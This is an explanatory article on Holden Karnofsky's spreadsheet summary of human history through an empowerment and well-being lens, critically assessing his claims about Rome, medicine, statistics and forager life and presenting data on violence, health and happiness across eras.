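# Holden Karnofsky's "Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)"

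## What the summary is and how Karnofsky made it

*Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)* is a post that Holden Karnofsky, an American who has worked in philanthropy and AI safety, published on his blog Cold Takes on 28 September 2021. It presents a color-coded spreadsheet he had made a few years earlier, summarizing all of human history with periods as columns and subjects as rows. He chose people and events solely by how much they changed what the average person could do or how well the average person lived. He therefore left out most rulers and wars and instead included science, medicine, slavery and the relations between men and women.

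Karnofsky is not a historian. He took a degree in social studies at Harvard in 2003 and worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. In 2007 he and his colleague Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He then co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He made the table while running Open Philanthropy, where he was chief executive, and later co-chief executive, until 2023. He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace before joining the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder.

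Karnofsky is a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, his profile page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He works mainly on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, credits him with leading work on the version that Anthropic released on 24 February 2026. He gave his own view of the changes the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

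Cold Takes dates from before all that. The name comes from Karnofsky's habit of writing most posts at least a month before he published them, and some much earlier. In the blog's *About (+highlights)*, he says one of its central attitudes is to imagine himself as an observer billions of years old, for whom anything that lasts a century is short-lived. A table that covers all of human history suits that attitude. The blog has since gone quiet. Its index shows new posts nearly every week from July 2021 to April 2022, then longer and longer gaps, and Karnofsky now says it is not a priority for him.

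Karnofsky made the table "a few years" before September 2021 and gives no closer date. On 13 July 2021 he opened the blog and began the "most important century" series, which argues that advanced AI could make this century the most important ever for humanity. He ended the series with a short overview on 23 September. Five days later he published the post about the table, in which he said he was now moving to "toned-down/less ambitious topics". On 5 October he began "Has Life Gotten Better?", a series about what a chart of average quality of life would look like if it started at the dawn of humanity. That series does not list the post as one of its parts, but its main chart draws on the post. When he published the post, Karnofsky was already promising to reduce the table to a single curve of the average person's quality of life.

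The table was one of the origins of Karnofsky's AI series, although the publication dates make it look like an afterthought. He writes that the project "originally started to make me feel that we live in a special time". He traces that feeling about the present to the table, but not his interest in AI. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of work on AI risk since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center, and the phrase "a few years" is too vague to show whether the table or his interest in AI came first.

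### The lens

Karnofsky uses "lens" to mean a definition of "what matters to me." It is stated before anyone starts collecting events, and it separates the important ones from the unimportant. His own lens is the average person's empowerment, meaning their options and capabilities, and well-being, meaning their health, safety, fulfillment and the like. He expressly includes the advance of science and technology in empowerment.

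Karnofsky's focus on the average person largely determines what the summary includes. A change in contraception or in care during childbirth matters a great deal because it affected so many lives, while a splendid court that most people never shared in matters little. Karnofsky calls "every twist and turn" in gender relations and in the treatment of homosexuality significant, because he thinks these probably affected many people's quality of life greatly and systematically. The rule measures influence in either direction, so the summary can include changes for the worse as readily as inventions.

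Karnofsky warns that empowerment and well-being are not the same thing, and that greater empowerment could bring lower well-being. A new way of mining, for example, lets people make things they could not make before, but it may also shorten miners' lives. He gives no formula for deciding whether an event that raised people's capabilities was bigger than one that made them safer, so the ranking depends on his judgment.

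In a footnote, Karnofsky argues that a history of empowerment and well-being need not be a history of progress, since one could apply the lens just as well if both had fallen, or had "wiggled around randomly". This seems right for well-being but is less convincing for empowerment, because the definition of empowerment includes science and technology, which people mostly accumulate over time. Karnofsky is confident that any later period shows greater empowerment than an earlier one, because it has a greater stock of ideas, innovations and technological capabilities. He presents this as something he found in the past, but the definition made it likely from the start.

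### Building the table

Karnofsky chose the lens, looked for the most important events under it in each subject and period, and put them in one table. Half of the table's twelve columns cover roughly the last 200 years. The post does not list the rows, but its focus on the natural sciences, medicine, mathematics, metallurgy, gender relations and slavery gives some idea of them. A more detailed version of the table includes the sources, which the post often omits.

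The post appeared the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Jamie Harris, who commented there that December, describes some of the summary's layout: a category called "Moral progress and human/civil rights", bold green highlighting on various Enlightenment ideas, and an "other" category that includes the French Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars.

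Karnofsky's table records changes that plainly mattered in themselves for empowerment or well-being, and mostly leaves out earlier developments that may have caused them. He explained this choice only when commenters asked. He told one commenter that including those developments would have made the project "a lot more unwieldy and more packed with judgment calls". He added that by default he doubts explanations that credit an idea for a change when the idea had already been around for centuries while almost nothing changed.

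Harris liked the table but thought that separating history into categories weakened it considerably. He asked whether Enlightenment ideas would have had the same influence if the French Revolution and Napoleon's wars had not spread them around Europe by force. The table lists the ideas and the wars separately, with nothing to connect them. He also pointed to several movements in which allies do most of the campaigning, rather than the people or animals who stand to benefit. These seem to have picked up from about the 1960s: environmentalism, animal rights, children's rights, Fair Trade, and the campaigns against abortion and the death penalty. Harris suspected that they shared some underlying social or economic force, which nobody would notice by studying one category at a time.

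Karnofsky broadly agreed. He wrote in January 2022 that he felt "very hazy" about many causal stories with several steps, that he had left them out where the case was unclear, and that this surely made the summary less informative. The choice is defensible for someone filling in a grid alone, but it means the table shows when important changes happened and gives much less information about why. An event's absence from the table is weak evidence that the event had no large effects later.

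### Why he recommends the exercise to non-experts

Karnofsky thinks other people should make such summaries, and that they don't need expertise to do it. One reason he gives is that looking for the highlights through a chosen lens, and then working out how to tell the whole story briefly, takes more active engagement than just reading history books and probably helps people remember the important points better. He bases this on his own experience and cites no research on it.

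He also values the finished summary, "if only" because it quickly gives readers a fairly thorough sense of his worldview and where they disagree with it. Because the summary has a lens, someone who objects to the absence of Charlemagne can say whether they disagree with the lens or with Karnofsky's knowledge of what Charlemagne did for the average person.

Karnofsky's last reason for summarizing history is that it is "a vulnerable thing to do, in a good way". He says almost everybody knows frighteningly little about history, and people usually respond by showing off the facts they know and avoiding the rest. A table with a cell for every subject and period makes that harder, because anyone can see which cells are blank or badly filled. Karnofsky asks readers to tell him about those cells.

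These are all good reasons to make a table, but they don't show that its contents are correct, and Karnofsky doesn't claim they do.

### The limits he states

Karnofsky calls the table "extremely amateur" and expects that a great many things are missing. He spent limited time on it and filled many of the cells with whatever he found in hurried Google and Wikipedia searches. He attaches the note "most confident doesn't mean confident" even to the takeaways he feels surest of.

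Karnofsky also thinks his sources are probably biased in countless ways by the worldviews, identities and assumptions of the people who wrote them. He found long-run data and timelines much harder to find for slavery and women's rights than for technology. This imbalance matters because the table is meant to compare subjects. If the technology rows look fuller, part of the reason may be that historians of technology have written more timelines. Under this lens, a change in women's legal position is no less important than a new instrument, but the table can only include changes that somebody has dated and written up.

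Karnofsky noticed that the table had ended up "heavily focused on the Western world", and he considers two explanations. The focus may reflect what happened, since the Scientific Revolution and the Industrial Revolution both began in the West, and people there may have been best placed to build on them for a time. He does not think this was inevitable, because other civilizations contributed much more to science and technology for long periods. Alternatively, his sources may misreport what people invented, where and when. He looked for evidence of such bias and found none, but he describes the search as extremely incomplete. The result deserves little weight, because anyone who relies on Google and Wikipedia will tend to miss whatever they leave out. He is most skeptical about art, where he doubts that the noteworthy work is as concentrated in the West as it appears in his sources.

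### The histories he could not find

Much of the difficulty, in Karnofsky's view, lies in how people write history. The books he learned from in the 20th century went through the key events of each period and only now and then set them against the broad trends. He checked one recent book to see whether standard history still works this way and decided that it largely does: growth and technology appear in it, but as one more item in a list that is mostly about who held power where. One book is a small sample. Still, it fits the trouble he had in finding the following:

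- Systematic accounts, going back as far as possible, of when each major state or empire changed its official rules on women's rights (to own property, hold power or vote), on religious freedom, on the treatment of ethnic groups and on the treatment of LGBTQ+ people.
- Collected estimates, with citations, of how many people were slaves and what share of marriages were arranged, by region and period.
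- Timelines with citations for most of the rows in his table, or concise narrative histories that list the milestones and explain them.
- Histories of science that pick out the discoveries most likely to have changed people's capabilities and quality of life, and show how they did so. The histories of chemistry he knew list the discovery of each element instead.

Karnofsky did have a model for the timelines, *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which he had written a post about eleven days earlier. He wanted something like it for gender relations. He also wanted a compact account of the main steps in metallurgy and how people arrived at them, and within hours a commenter recommended a blog post on the history of steel.

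Other commenters responded to his complaint about historians. Ben Stewart pointed to *The History Manifesto*, in which Jo Guldi and David Armitage lament that historians study ever smaller topics and shorter stretches of time, and noted that the book had met significant pushback. Charles He thought the picture of history as a string of dates was unfair to good history books, and named *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and *Why Nations Fail* as popular works that tell a very big story. Karnofsky agreed that a number of books tell such stories well, and explained that he was complaining about an impression he sometimes gets from "history people" that one should avoid telling them.

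Karnofsky had said that the works on his list should be reasonably straightforward to put together. Charles He suggested that Karnofsky, who was running a foundation at the time, use its existing resources, such as hiring, contractors and ties with academics, to get them written. Karnofsky thanked him for the kind words but did not take up the suggestion in his reply.

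## Which people and events the table ranks high and low

Karnofsky names people and events that seem underrated or overrated to him when he judges them by what they did for the average person, but he does not score the entries in his table. He is comparing them with their usual reputations, so an event he calls overrated may still have mattered.

Rulers lose the most standing in Karnofsky's table. He considers "the vast majority of rulers, wars, and empires rising and falling" overrated, leaves out Charlemagne and William of Orange, and does not see the fall of the Roman Empire as a clear turning point. He thinks the development of lenses was far more important.

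### The people and events he moves up

Karnofsky begins the story of lenses with Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote a treatise on optics in the early 11th century. Karnofsky guesses that this work on how curved glass bends light was immensely useful for developing spectacles, which reached Europe in the 1200s. Scientists later used microscopes and telescopes for some of the key work of the Scientific Revolution. These later steps are well established. Galileo, for example, saw the moons of Jupiter through a telescope in 1610. The link between Ibn al-Haytham and spectacles is a guess because nobody knows who made the first European spectacles, in Italy in the 1280s, or whether they had read any optics.

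Karnofsky credits the Tanzimat, a series of mid-19th-century reforms in the Ottoman Empire, with abolishing the slave trade, declaring all religions politically equal and decriminalizing homosexuality. He says that accounts of early reform tend to focus on Europe and the United States. The Ottomans were early to decriminalize homosexuality. Their 1858 penal code did not punish sex between consenting men, while men in England could go to prison for it until 1967. But Karnofsky overstates what the reforms did about slavery. The sultan banned the trade in enslaved Africans in 1857, fifty years after Britain banned its own slave trade, but he exempted the Hejaz in western Arabia, and slavery itself stayed legal.

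Two entries concern how people organize science. Karnofsky believes that government funding for science soared after the Second World War and that science then became a mainstream career, although well-known breakthroughs came less often afterward. He also thinks Alexandra Elbakyan, the founder of Sci-Hub, may have done more for science than any scientist in a long time. Sci-Hub is a website that gives free access to millions of research papers that publishers charge for.

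Metallurgy is on the list because it developed so gradually. Karnofsky dates major innovations to about 5000 and 2000 BCE, and guesses that people made them mostly by trial and error. He also lists factory farming and institutionalized homophobia as changes for the worse. He believes, with little confidence, that homophobia of this kind arose around the year 0 and then spread over most of the globe, whereas inequality between men and women is as old as humanity.

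The oddest entry is Porphyry, an ancient Greek philosopher who wrote a book against eating animals. Karnofsky asks whether this is more impressive than Aristotle's work. It may be, but Karnofsky's lens is supposed to measure influence on the average person, and few people changed their diet because of Porphyry.

### Medicine before and after the 1840s

As far as Karnofsky can tell, medicine did very little for thousands of years, and surgery may have killed as many people as it saved. Surgery changed in the mid-19th century. Anesthesia, which a Boston dentist demonstrated with ether in 1846, let surgeons operate on patients who felt nothing. Carbolic acid, which Joseph Lister began using on wounds in 1865, killed the germs that caused infection.

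Karnofsky then gives much of the credit for modern drugs to the chemist Paul Ehrlich (not the author of *The Population Bomb*). Researchers already knew that a clothing dye stained only some parts of a sample under the microscope. Ehrlich reasoned that if a dye could bind to only one kind of molecule, a drug could too. He looked for such chemicals and found the first effective treatment for syphilis. The same idea underlies chemotherapy, in which doctors give a poison that attacks only certain kinds of cells.

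Smallpox is the big exception to Karnofsky's claim about earlier medicine, and he does not mention it. People in China, India, Africa and the Ottoman Empire had long practiced inoculation, deliberately giving healthy people a usually mild case of the disease. During the Boston epidemic of 1721, about 2 percent of the people the physician Zabdiel Boylston inoculated died, compared with about 14 percent of those who caught smallpox naturally. In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a much milder disease, also protected people. Several European governments made vaccination compulsory within the next twenty years. Karnofsky's date therefore works for surgery and most drugs, but doctors could prevent one of the worst diseases half a century earlier. The omission is also relevant to his worry that the table leans too far toward the West, because Europeans learned inoculation from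 elsewhere.

To show how much health has improved, Karnofsky cites "one analysis", which found that a century of gains in life expectancy was worth about as much as all the measured growth in world output over the same period. He refers only to "chapter 1" of a book, but the analysis is almost certainly William Nordhaus's essay "The Health of Nations". GiveWell's blog post *Returns to life sciences funding* (2014) attributes the same finding to chapter 1 of *Measuring the Gains from Medical Research*, which is Nordhaus's essay. Karnofsky evidently wrote the post, since he answers its readers as its author.

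The method estimates the dollar value of longer life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $3,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the group would pay $3 million to prevent one expected death. An economist can then apply that figure to the fall in death rates over a century. Nordhaus also asked friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. According to a research summary by the economist Charles Jones (2013), life expectancy in the United States rose from less than 50 years to 77 over that century, while average incomes grew about sevenfold. Nordhaus concluded that the two changes were about equally valuable.

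His comparison was for the United States, so Karnofsky stretches it by applying it to world output. It also counts every added year of life, whether from a drug, a vaccine, clean water or better food. It supports Karnofsky's view that the world may have improved most in health, but it doesn't show how much surgeons or Ehrlich contributed.

### When probability and statistics began

Karnofsky lists seven foundations of quantitative work, which he dates to between 1760 and 1812: the line chart, the bar chart, the pie chart, the idea of probability, the normal distribution, Bayes's theorem and the first known case-control experiment. He credits William Playfair with inventing the charts, and Laplace and Gauss with much of the rest.

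Four of the seven fit. Playfair published line and bar charts in 1786 and a pie chart in 1801. Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, appeared in print in 1763.

Karnofsky dates probability a century too late. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out in letters how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they have to stop a game early, by calculating each player's chance of winning from that point. The normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes how many kinds of measurements spread around their average, is also older than his dates. Abraham de Moivre derived it in 1733 as a shortcut for calculating the chances of getting a given number of heads in many coin tosses. Gauss and Laplace later made it a general tool for handling measurement errors, which is probably why Karnofsky credits them.

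The last item is hard to identify. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Epidemiologists usually trace the modern form to Janet Lane-Claypon's 1926 work on breast cancer. If Karnofsky means a controlled trial, in which an experimenter treats some patients differently from others, the famous early example is James Lind's 1747 test of scurvy remedies.

Karnofsky describes a second burst at the end of the 19th century, when Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation, regression, the standard deviation and p-values. That description holds up well, but what he calls the first burst took place over about 150 years. His larger point still stands, since almost everything on the list is less than four centuries old.

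### Greece and Rome

Karnofsky is harshest about the ancient Mediterranean. He finds no sustained push against slavery in ancient Greece, no signs of feminism and "nothing that helped with health or wealth or peace". He has seen some signs that Athens was especially bad for women, even for its time. He can "barely see any sign" of Rome in measures of quality of life or among his table's key events, and he is not sure he would mention it if he taught a history class.

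One reason may be the width of his columns. He says most of the headlines "from this period" came from China or the Islamic Empire, but Islam began in the 7th century, after the western Roman Empire had fallen, so the column that includes Rome seems to cover several later centuries too. Three columns cover roughly the first 6,000 years of civilization, an average of about 2,000 years each, and a column covering that much time can easily omit a rise and fall that took a few hundred years.

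Karnofsky later published evidence that Rome had a large effect. His *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* quotes at length from *The Measure of Civilization* by the historian Ian Morris. Morris estimates that the energy used per person in the Mediterranean, for food and everything else, rose strongly during the first millennium BCE and peaked between 100 BCE and 200 CE. That rise includes classical Greece, so it also counts against the claim that nothing there helped with wealth. By the first centuries CE, typical Roman houses were bigger than Greek ones had been, and good plumbing, roofs and foundations had spread far down the social ladder. One dump in the city of Rome holds the remains of 25 million pots that had carried olive oil. Morris writes that trade networks were denser in 200 CE than at any later time until at least the 17th century. In the 500 years after 200 CE,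 wood and clay replaced stone and brick, sewers stopped working and long-distance trade declined.

After reading Morris, Karnofsky accepted that incomes had risen by about the year 0, and guessed that this did people some good. He still found it plausible that people were getting richer and more powerful without becoming better off.

Recent work on skeletons partly supports him. For *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk collected bone measurements from more than 10,000 adults born between 500 BC and AD 750. Children who are ill or badly fed grow less, so long bones give some idea of health early in life. They combined the lengths of four arm and leg bones into an index and tracked it in fifty-year steps. The index fell from the second century BC, reached its lowest point in the late first century AD, when Rome was near the height of its power,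 and rose fastest after about 400. This contradicts Morris, who lists falling stature among the signs of Rome's decline.

Material living standards, by contrast, improved. Jongman and colleagues cite evidence that family incomes in Roman Egypt grew from about twice to about four times subsistence before an epidemic struck in 165, and that people across the empire ate more meat, fruit and vegetables. They think crowded cities and busy trade routes spread disease, and conclude that Romans "paid a health price for their material wealth". But the skeletal evidence has a serious gap. Many Romans of the peak period cremated their dead, perhaps especially the better-off, so the surviving bones may come disproportionately from the poor.

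England allows a comparison between town and country. Pitt (2025), in *Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on England*, examined the skeletons of 372 children who died before the age of three and a half and 274 women of childbearing age. She compared Iron Age burials with Roman ones:

| Share with signs of poor health | Iron Age | Roman countryside | Roman towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with any lesion | 26.0% | 41.0% | 61.5% |
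| Children with defects in tooth enamel | 4.5% | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| Women with any lesion | 62.1% | 63.5% | 81.1% |
| Women with signs of vitamin C or D deficiency | 1.1% | 4.3% | 28.8% |

*New study confirms that Roman urbanism was bad for health* (2025), a summary by *Antiquity*, the journal that published the study, reports that health declined only in urban centers. That is true of the women studied, but the children also did worse in the countryside. Pitt suggests that poor health in towns was due to overcrowding, pollution, a cereal-heavy diet, and lead from water pipes and cookware. She also found stunted growth much more often in Roman children than in Iron Age children, but about three quarters of the Iron Age infants she could measure were newborns or close to it, too young to show stunting, which appeared only from about six months.

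The archaeologist Kim Bowes has studied the nine in ten Romans outside the elite, about 54 million people according to *Surviving Rome* (2026), World Archaeology's review of her book of the same name. Many of them could buy pepper from thousands of miles away and several sets of colorful clothes, according to the introduction to her Conversations with Tyler interview, *Kim Bowes on the Economic Lives of Rome's Ninety Percent* (2026). In the interview, she says that a house for five people probably had no bathroom and that waste ended up in the street in cities without good drains. She is less optimistic about incomes than Jongman and colleagues. Owen (2025) writes in *History's Earliest Hustlers* that she describes people who consumed a lot on low incomes, relied on credit and pawned their belongings.

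Karnofsky was right to doubt that Rome made ordinary people healthier, but wrong to see barely any sign that it affected their lives. Ordinary Romans had more goods and wider trade, which count as empowerment under his lens, and many had worse health, which counts as lower well-being. Both changes count as Rome's influence because his lens includes changes for better or worse.

### What a list of outcomes leaves out

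Rome and Greece may also have mattered through their later influence. A commenter, SammyDMartin, suggested two ways this could have happened. The Roman Empire spread Christianity across Europe, and many people argue that the golden rule turned Christians against slavery. Greek moral philosophy inspired the Western tradition that produced the Enlightenment, whose ideals led to abolition. The commenter asked whether Karnofsky doubted such stories or considered them outside the project's scope. Karnofsky answered "some of both", partly because he distrusted ideas that supposedly took centuries to have an effect.

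Abolition did come long after the golden rule. Christians kept slaves for well over a thousand years, and American slaveholders quoted the Bible to defend themselves. This is good evidence that the golden rule could not end slavery by itself, but much weaker evidence that abolition would have come without it. Quakers and evangelical Protestants led the British campaign against the slave trade and argued from their faith. Their ideas may not have had much effect without newspapers, mass petitions and a parliament that could respond.

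Karnofsky does not apply this skepticism evenly. His link between Ibn al-Haytham's treatise and the first European spectacles, which came more than 250 years later, is a guess.

Jamie Harris's objection about Napoleon is harder to dismiss, because the delays between events and their effects are short. Harris suggested that without the wars, some Enlightenment thinkers might have ended up as curiosities, much like Porphyry. A case on Karnofsky's own list supports Harris. French revolutionaries removed sodomy from the criminal law in 1791, and Napoleon's penal code of 1810 also left it out. Ottoman officials used that code as the model for their own in 1858. One of the reforms Karnofsky calls underrated therefore traces back less than seventy years to events that his table puts under "other".

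Karnofsky conceded Harris's general point, but Muehlhauser also sets causes aside in writing about long-run well-being. He says his main aim is to assess how large the changes were, without arguing for a particular causal story. That works well for measuring change, but it is a problem for a list of overrated events, because an event's influence on the average person includes its indirect effects. The table can show that surgical patients gained far more in the 1840s than in any Roman century, but this doesn't establish that the Roman Empire is overrated. That judgment depends on everything that followed from the empire, which Karnofsky mostly chose not to trace.

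### History as one story

Karnofsky complains about "history people", who seem to him to think that past societies were too varied for a single narrative. He disagrees because he sees population and empowerment both rising consistently, and he thinks it reasonable to expect such consistent trends to produce others. He compares the history he learned at school to a summary of *Star Wars* that accurately gives the weather on two planets for each day of the story but leaves out the plot.

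*The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), by the British historian Herbert Butterfield, is the classic warning against stories of this kind. Butterfield objected to historians who divided the people of the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it. Such historians look for whatever resembles the present and then trace a line from it to the present. He thought the danger grew as historians abridged more, so his warning is especially relevant to a history of the world in one table. Porphyry looks like an example, since he seems to be on the list mainly for a view that some people now admire.

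Karnofsky can partly answer Butterfield, because he states what he is selecting for and includes changes for the worse. His trends also hold up fairly well for the whole world over long periods, but they fail over shorter ones. The Black Death cut the world's population in the 14th century, and people in much of western Europe had worse houses, roads and drains in 700 than in 200. Karnofsky also expects one consistent trend to produce others, but for about two centuries Romans earned more and ate better while their skeletons suggest that their health was getting worse.

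## Whether life got better, period by period

Karnofsky thinks the charts used to argue that life is getting better rarely go back far enough. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he counts 73 figures in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that makes this case. Only six begin before 1700, and only one, for the size of the world economy, begins before 1300. He doesn't blame Pinker, whose subject is the period since the Enlightenment. But charts that start so late can't show whether people's lives usually improve as they accumulate knowledge, or whether the last few centuries are an exception.

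Karnofsky concludes that life probably got worse when people took up farming, then changed for thousands of years in ways nobody can trace. It improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution and is now better than ever. He is much surer about the last two centuries than about anything earlier.

### The sixteen properties

Karnofsky explains his method in the second post of the series, *Has life gotten better?*, which covers the industrial era. He did not want to measure quality of life by happiness alone, because that would commit him to a disputed philosophical theory and because data on happiness are scarce. Instead he brainstormed 16 properties of a good life and sorted them by how easily researchers can measure them:

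- **Easiest:** poverty, hunger, physical health and violence.
- **Harder:** mental health, addiction, discrimination, treatment of children, use of time, self-assessed well-being, education, and friendship and community.
- **Hardest:** freedom, relationships, job satisfaction, and meaning and fulfillment.

He gives the properties no weights, so his overall verdict on a period is a judgment.

Karnofsky relies mostly on systematic data, meaning that someone applied the same rules to different periods. This excludes diaries and historians' portraits of an age. He thinks it could take years to understand even one 20-year period in one place from such material, and that people with only a few clues tend to romanticize or demonize the past. With systematic data, readers can check his work. But this approach leaves him with very little evidence on most of the 16 properties he lists. When he compares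 early foragers (hunter-gatherers) with people in rich countries today, he marks nine properties as unknown or disputed, including mental health, friendship, freedom and meaning.

Karnofsky's list may favor the present. Marc Simard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people in a very religious society might judge progress by how many of them were going to heaven. They would see the modern decline in churchgoing as a disaster, but the list doesn't include it. Karnofsky drew ideas for the list from Pinker's book, the statistics website Our World in Data, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and utopian literature. Most of these are modern, so the list may well favor things that modern people have worked to improve.

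### Before agriculture

High child mortality is the clearest evidence against an early paradise. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky averages figures for modern forager societies and finds that about 20 percent of children died before age 1 and 35 percent before 15. In another collection he cites, 49 percent died before 15. Today no country loses more than 15 percent of its children by that age, and rich countries lose less than 1 percent.

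Modern foragers are also short, which suggests that they were badly fed as children. Men average under 5 feet 3 inches in six of the seven societies with data, compared with 5 feet 9 inches in the United States. But in a footnote Karnofsky cites an estimate of about 5 feet 8.5 inches for men among the earliest modern humans in Europe. Today's foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want, so their height may be a poor guide to how tall people were before agriculture.

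The evidence on violence is thinner. For *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*, Karnofsky went through 30 societies and could identify only three as nomadic foragers, the people he thinks most resemble early humans.

| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Murngin | 330 |
| Tiwi | 160 |
| !Kung | 42 |
| World today, high estimate | 35.4 |
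| World today, low estimate | 7.4 |

The low estimate for today covers interpersonal violence, armed conflict and terrorism. The high estimate adds executions, poisonings, suicides and road deaths, because the forager figures may include some deaths other than killings. The !Kung rate is almost six times the low estimate and barely above the high one. The Tiwi figure comes from a report that at least 16 men died in feuds in one decade, which may have been unusually bad.

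Thomson and Halstead later examined the question much more thoroughly in *Violence Before Agriculture*, as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. They used only forager groups that plausibly resemble people before farming, and compiled data on 13,732 skeletons. They found that the rate of violent death in the median forager group was about 1.7 times the 20th century's, while the skeletons suggest about 1.4 times. They put the pre-farming rate at 13 or more times that of 2000–2019. The gap with the 20th century is small enough that better medicine might explain it, since doctors now save people who would once have died of their wounds. Thomson and Halstead call all this evidence very unreliable. Only 154 of the skeletons are more than 14,000 years old, though humans have existed for about 300,000 years.

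Whether foragers had more leisure depends on what counts as work. A well-known estimate of 12 to 19 hours a week for the !Kung covered only the time they spent getting food in the bush. Cooking, toolmaking, child care and other chores bring the total to well over 40 hours, and Karnofsky leaves the question open. But counting chores raises modern totals too. An interviewee on PBS estimated that foragers spend five or six hours a day on work of all kinds, while American men spend about nine. Foragers may well have had more free time. Karnofsky argues that leisure is much less attractive to people in poor health who don't have enough to eat.

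Happiness could matter more, but Karnofsky had found no systematic data on it until a commenter told him about a 2020 survey of 145 Hadza foragers in Tanzania. The Hadza averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, above every other population in the comparison. In *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, he guessed that much of the difference came from how people understood the questions, and he asked for more studies of this kind.

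Later surveys had mixed results. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites, most of which had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. It exceeded 8 at four sites, about as high as in the richest countries, and was as low as 5.1 elsewhere. However, many of these people farm, fish or herd animals. *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* (Gurven, Buoro and colleagues, 2024) reports averages for two groups of hunter-gatherers, 3.8 out of 5 for the Baka and 3.2 for the Punan, both between "fair" and "good".

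In *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, Basilico (2026) found that countries with more ancestry from gathering societies report more happiness. But that ancestry averages only 0.048 percent, or about one person in 2,000, so it is hard to see how it could make a whole country happier. Basilico warns against reading the link as causal.

The surveys show that people can be poor and still satisfied, so foragers' bad health is weaker evidence that they were unhappy. But the surveys cover only people in the modern world, not anyone who lived before agriculture. Karnofsky says better data on happiness could lead him to think that science and technology have done more harm than good.

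### From the first farms to 1300

Karnofsky thinks farming made the average person's life worse because it moved people from nomadic bands into settled societies, which had permanent leaders and often slaves. He also thinks settled societies were more violent. In Cold Takes' comparison, the median rate of violent death is 420 per 100,000 people a year for all 30 societies, most of them probably settled, and 160 for the three nomadic groups. From this and a few similar comparisons, he guesses that the rate roughly doubled. Thomson and Halstead also conclude that farming increased lethal violence, probably through war. Nomads can flee more easily because they have no food stores or fixed homes.

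Karnofsky finds no clear early benefit to offset these losses. Children seem to have died about as often as before, and men stayed about the same height. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* (2026) describes evidence from ancient DNA that animal-borne diseases appeared about 6,500 years ago and peaked about 5,000 years ago, when keeping livestock was widespread. That is more than 5,000 years after Karnofsky's date for the start of agriculture, so some of the damage to health may have come long after the first farms.

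Archaeologists often judge the health of early farmers from marks on their bones, including porous patches in the skull that doctors rarely look for in living patients. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (2025) reports that these patches also occur in people alive today and predict markers of adult immune function. This makes the patches more credible evidence of poor health.

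Karnofsky doesn't accept the simple story of steady progress, but he says he might if the lowest estimates of ancient foragers' life expectancy are right, because in that case health may have improved slowly through most of history. Modern foragers have a life expectancy at birth of about 35 years, similar to Sweden's in the 1750s, but estimates from ancient skeletons are closer to 20. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* (2026) gives a range of 20 to 40, which is too wide to show which figure is right.

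Karnofsky calls the time between the rise of farming and 1300 the "mystery period". Child mortality looks flat from about 400 BCE, as does height in Europe from about the year 0. Incomes rose for a time, most visibly in Rome, without a clear gain in health. He wondered why he could find so little work that used skeletons to study violence in these centuries. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (2025) now does this for the central Andes, using head and face injuries in 7,983 adults. Violence was lower when the climate was stable and population pressure was low. At least in this region, violence seems to have depended on local conditions rather than steadily falling or rising.

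### Homicide, war and atrocity after 1300

Court records allow estimates of homicide rates in parts of Europe from about 1300. Karnofsky's 2015 GiveWell post, *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?*, gives the average European rate as 32 per 100,000 people a year in the 13th and 14th centuries, 41 in the 15th, 19 in the 16th and 3.2 in the 18th. Early courts probably missed many killings, so the real fall may have been larger. Karnofsky also notes that governments began to ban torture and that world income per person grew by about 20 percent between 1300 and 1700. He guesses that if health improved before the Industrial Revolution, most of the improvement came in this period.

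Pinker treats the fall in homicide as part of a long decline in violence. Karnofsky objected that Pinker never added homicides to deaths from wars and atrocities, so he tried it himself. He took the hundred deadliest episodes in history from a book by Matthew White, spread each death toll evenly over the years the episode lasted, and divided by world population. *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* gives the results:

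| Century | Deaths from wars and atrocities per 100,000 people per year | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 12th | 11.2 | Fang La Rebellion (40%) |
| 13th | 98.0 | Genghis Khan (90%) |
| 14th | 54.7 | Timur (56%) |
| 15th | 20.8 | Timur (29%) |
| 16th | 30.4 | Atlantic slave trade (30%) |
| 17th | 104.9 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) |
| 18th | 33.3 | Famines in British India (34%) |
| 19th | 44.6 | Taiping Rebellion (36%) |
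| 20th | 81.1 | Second World War (33%) |

The rate does not exceed 37.6 in any century before the 13th, and it shows no clear trend afterward. The ranking depends heavily on a few doubtful numbers. For example, White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan, while another estimate is 11 to 15 million. Using the lower estimate would by itself cut the 13th-century rate from 98 to between 34 and 43.

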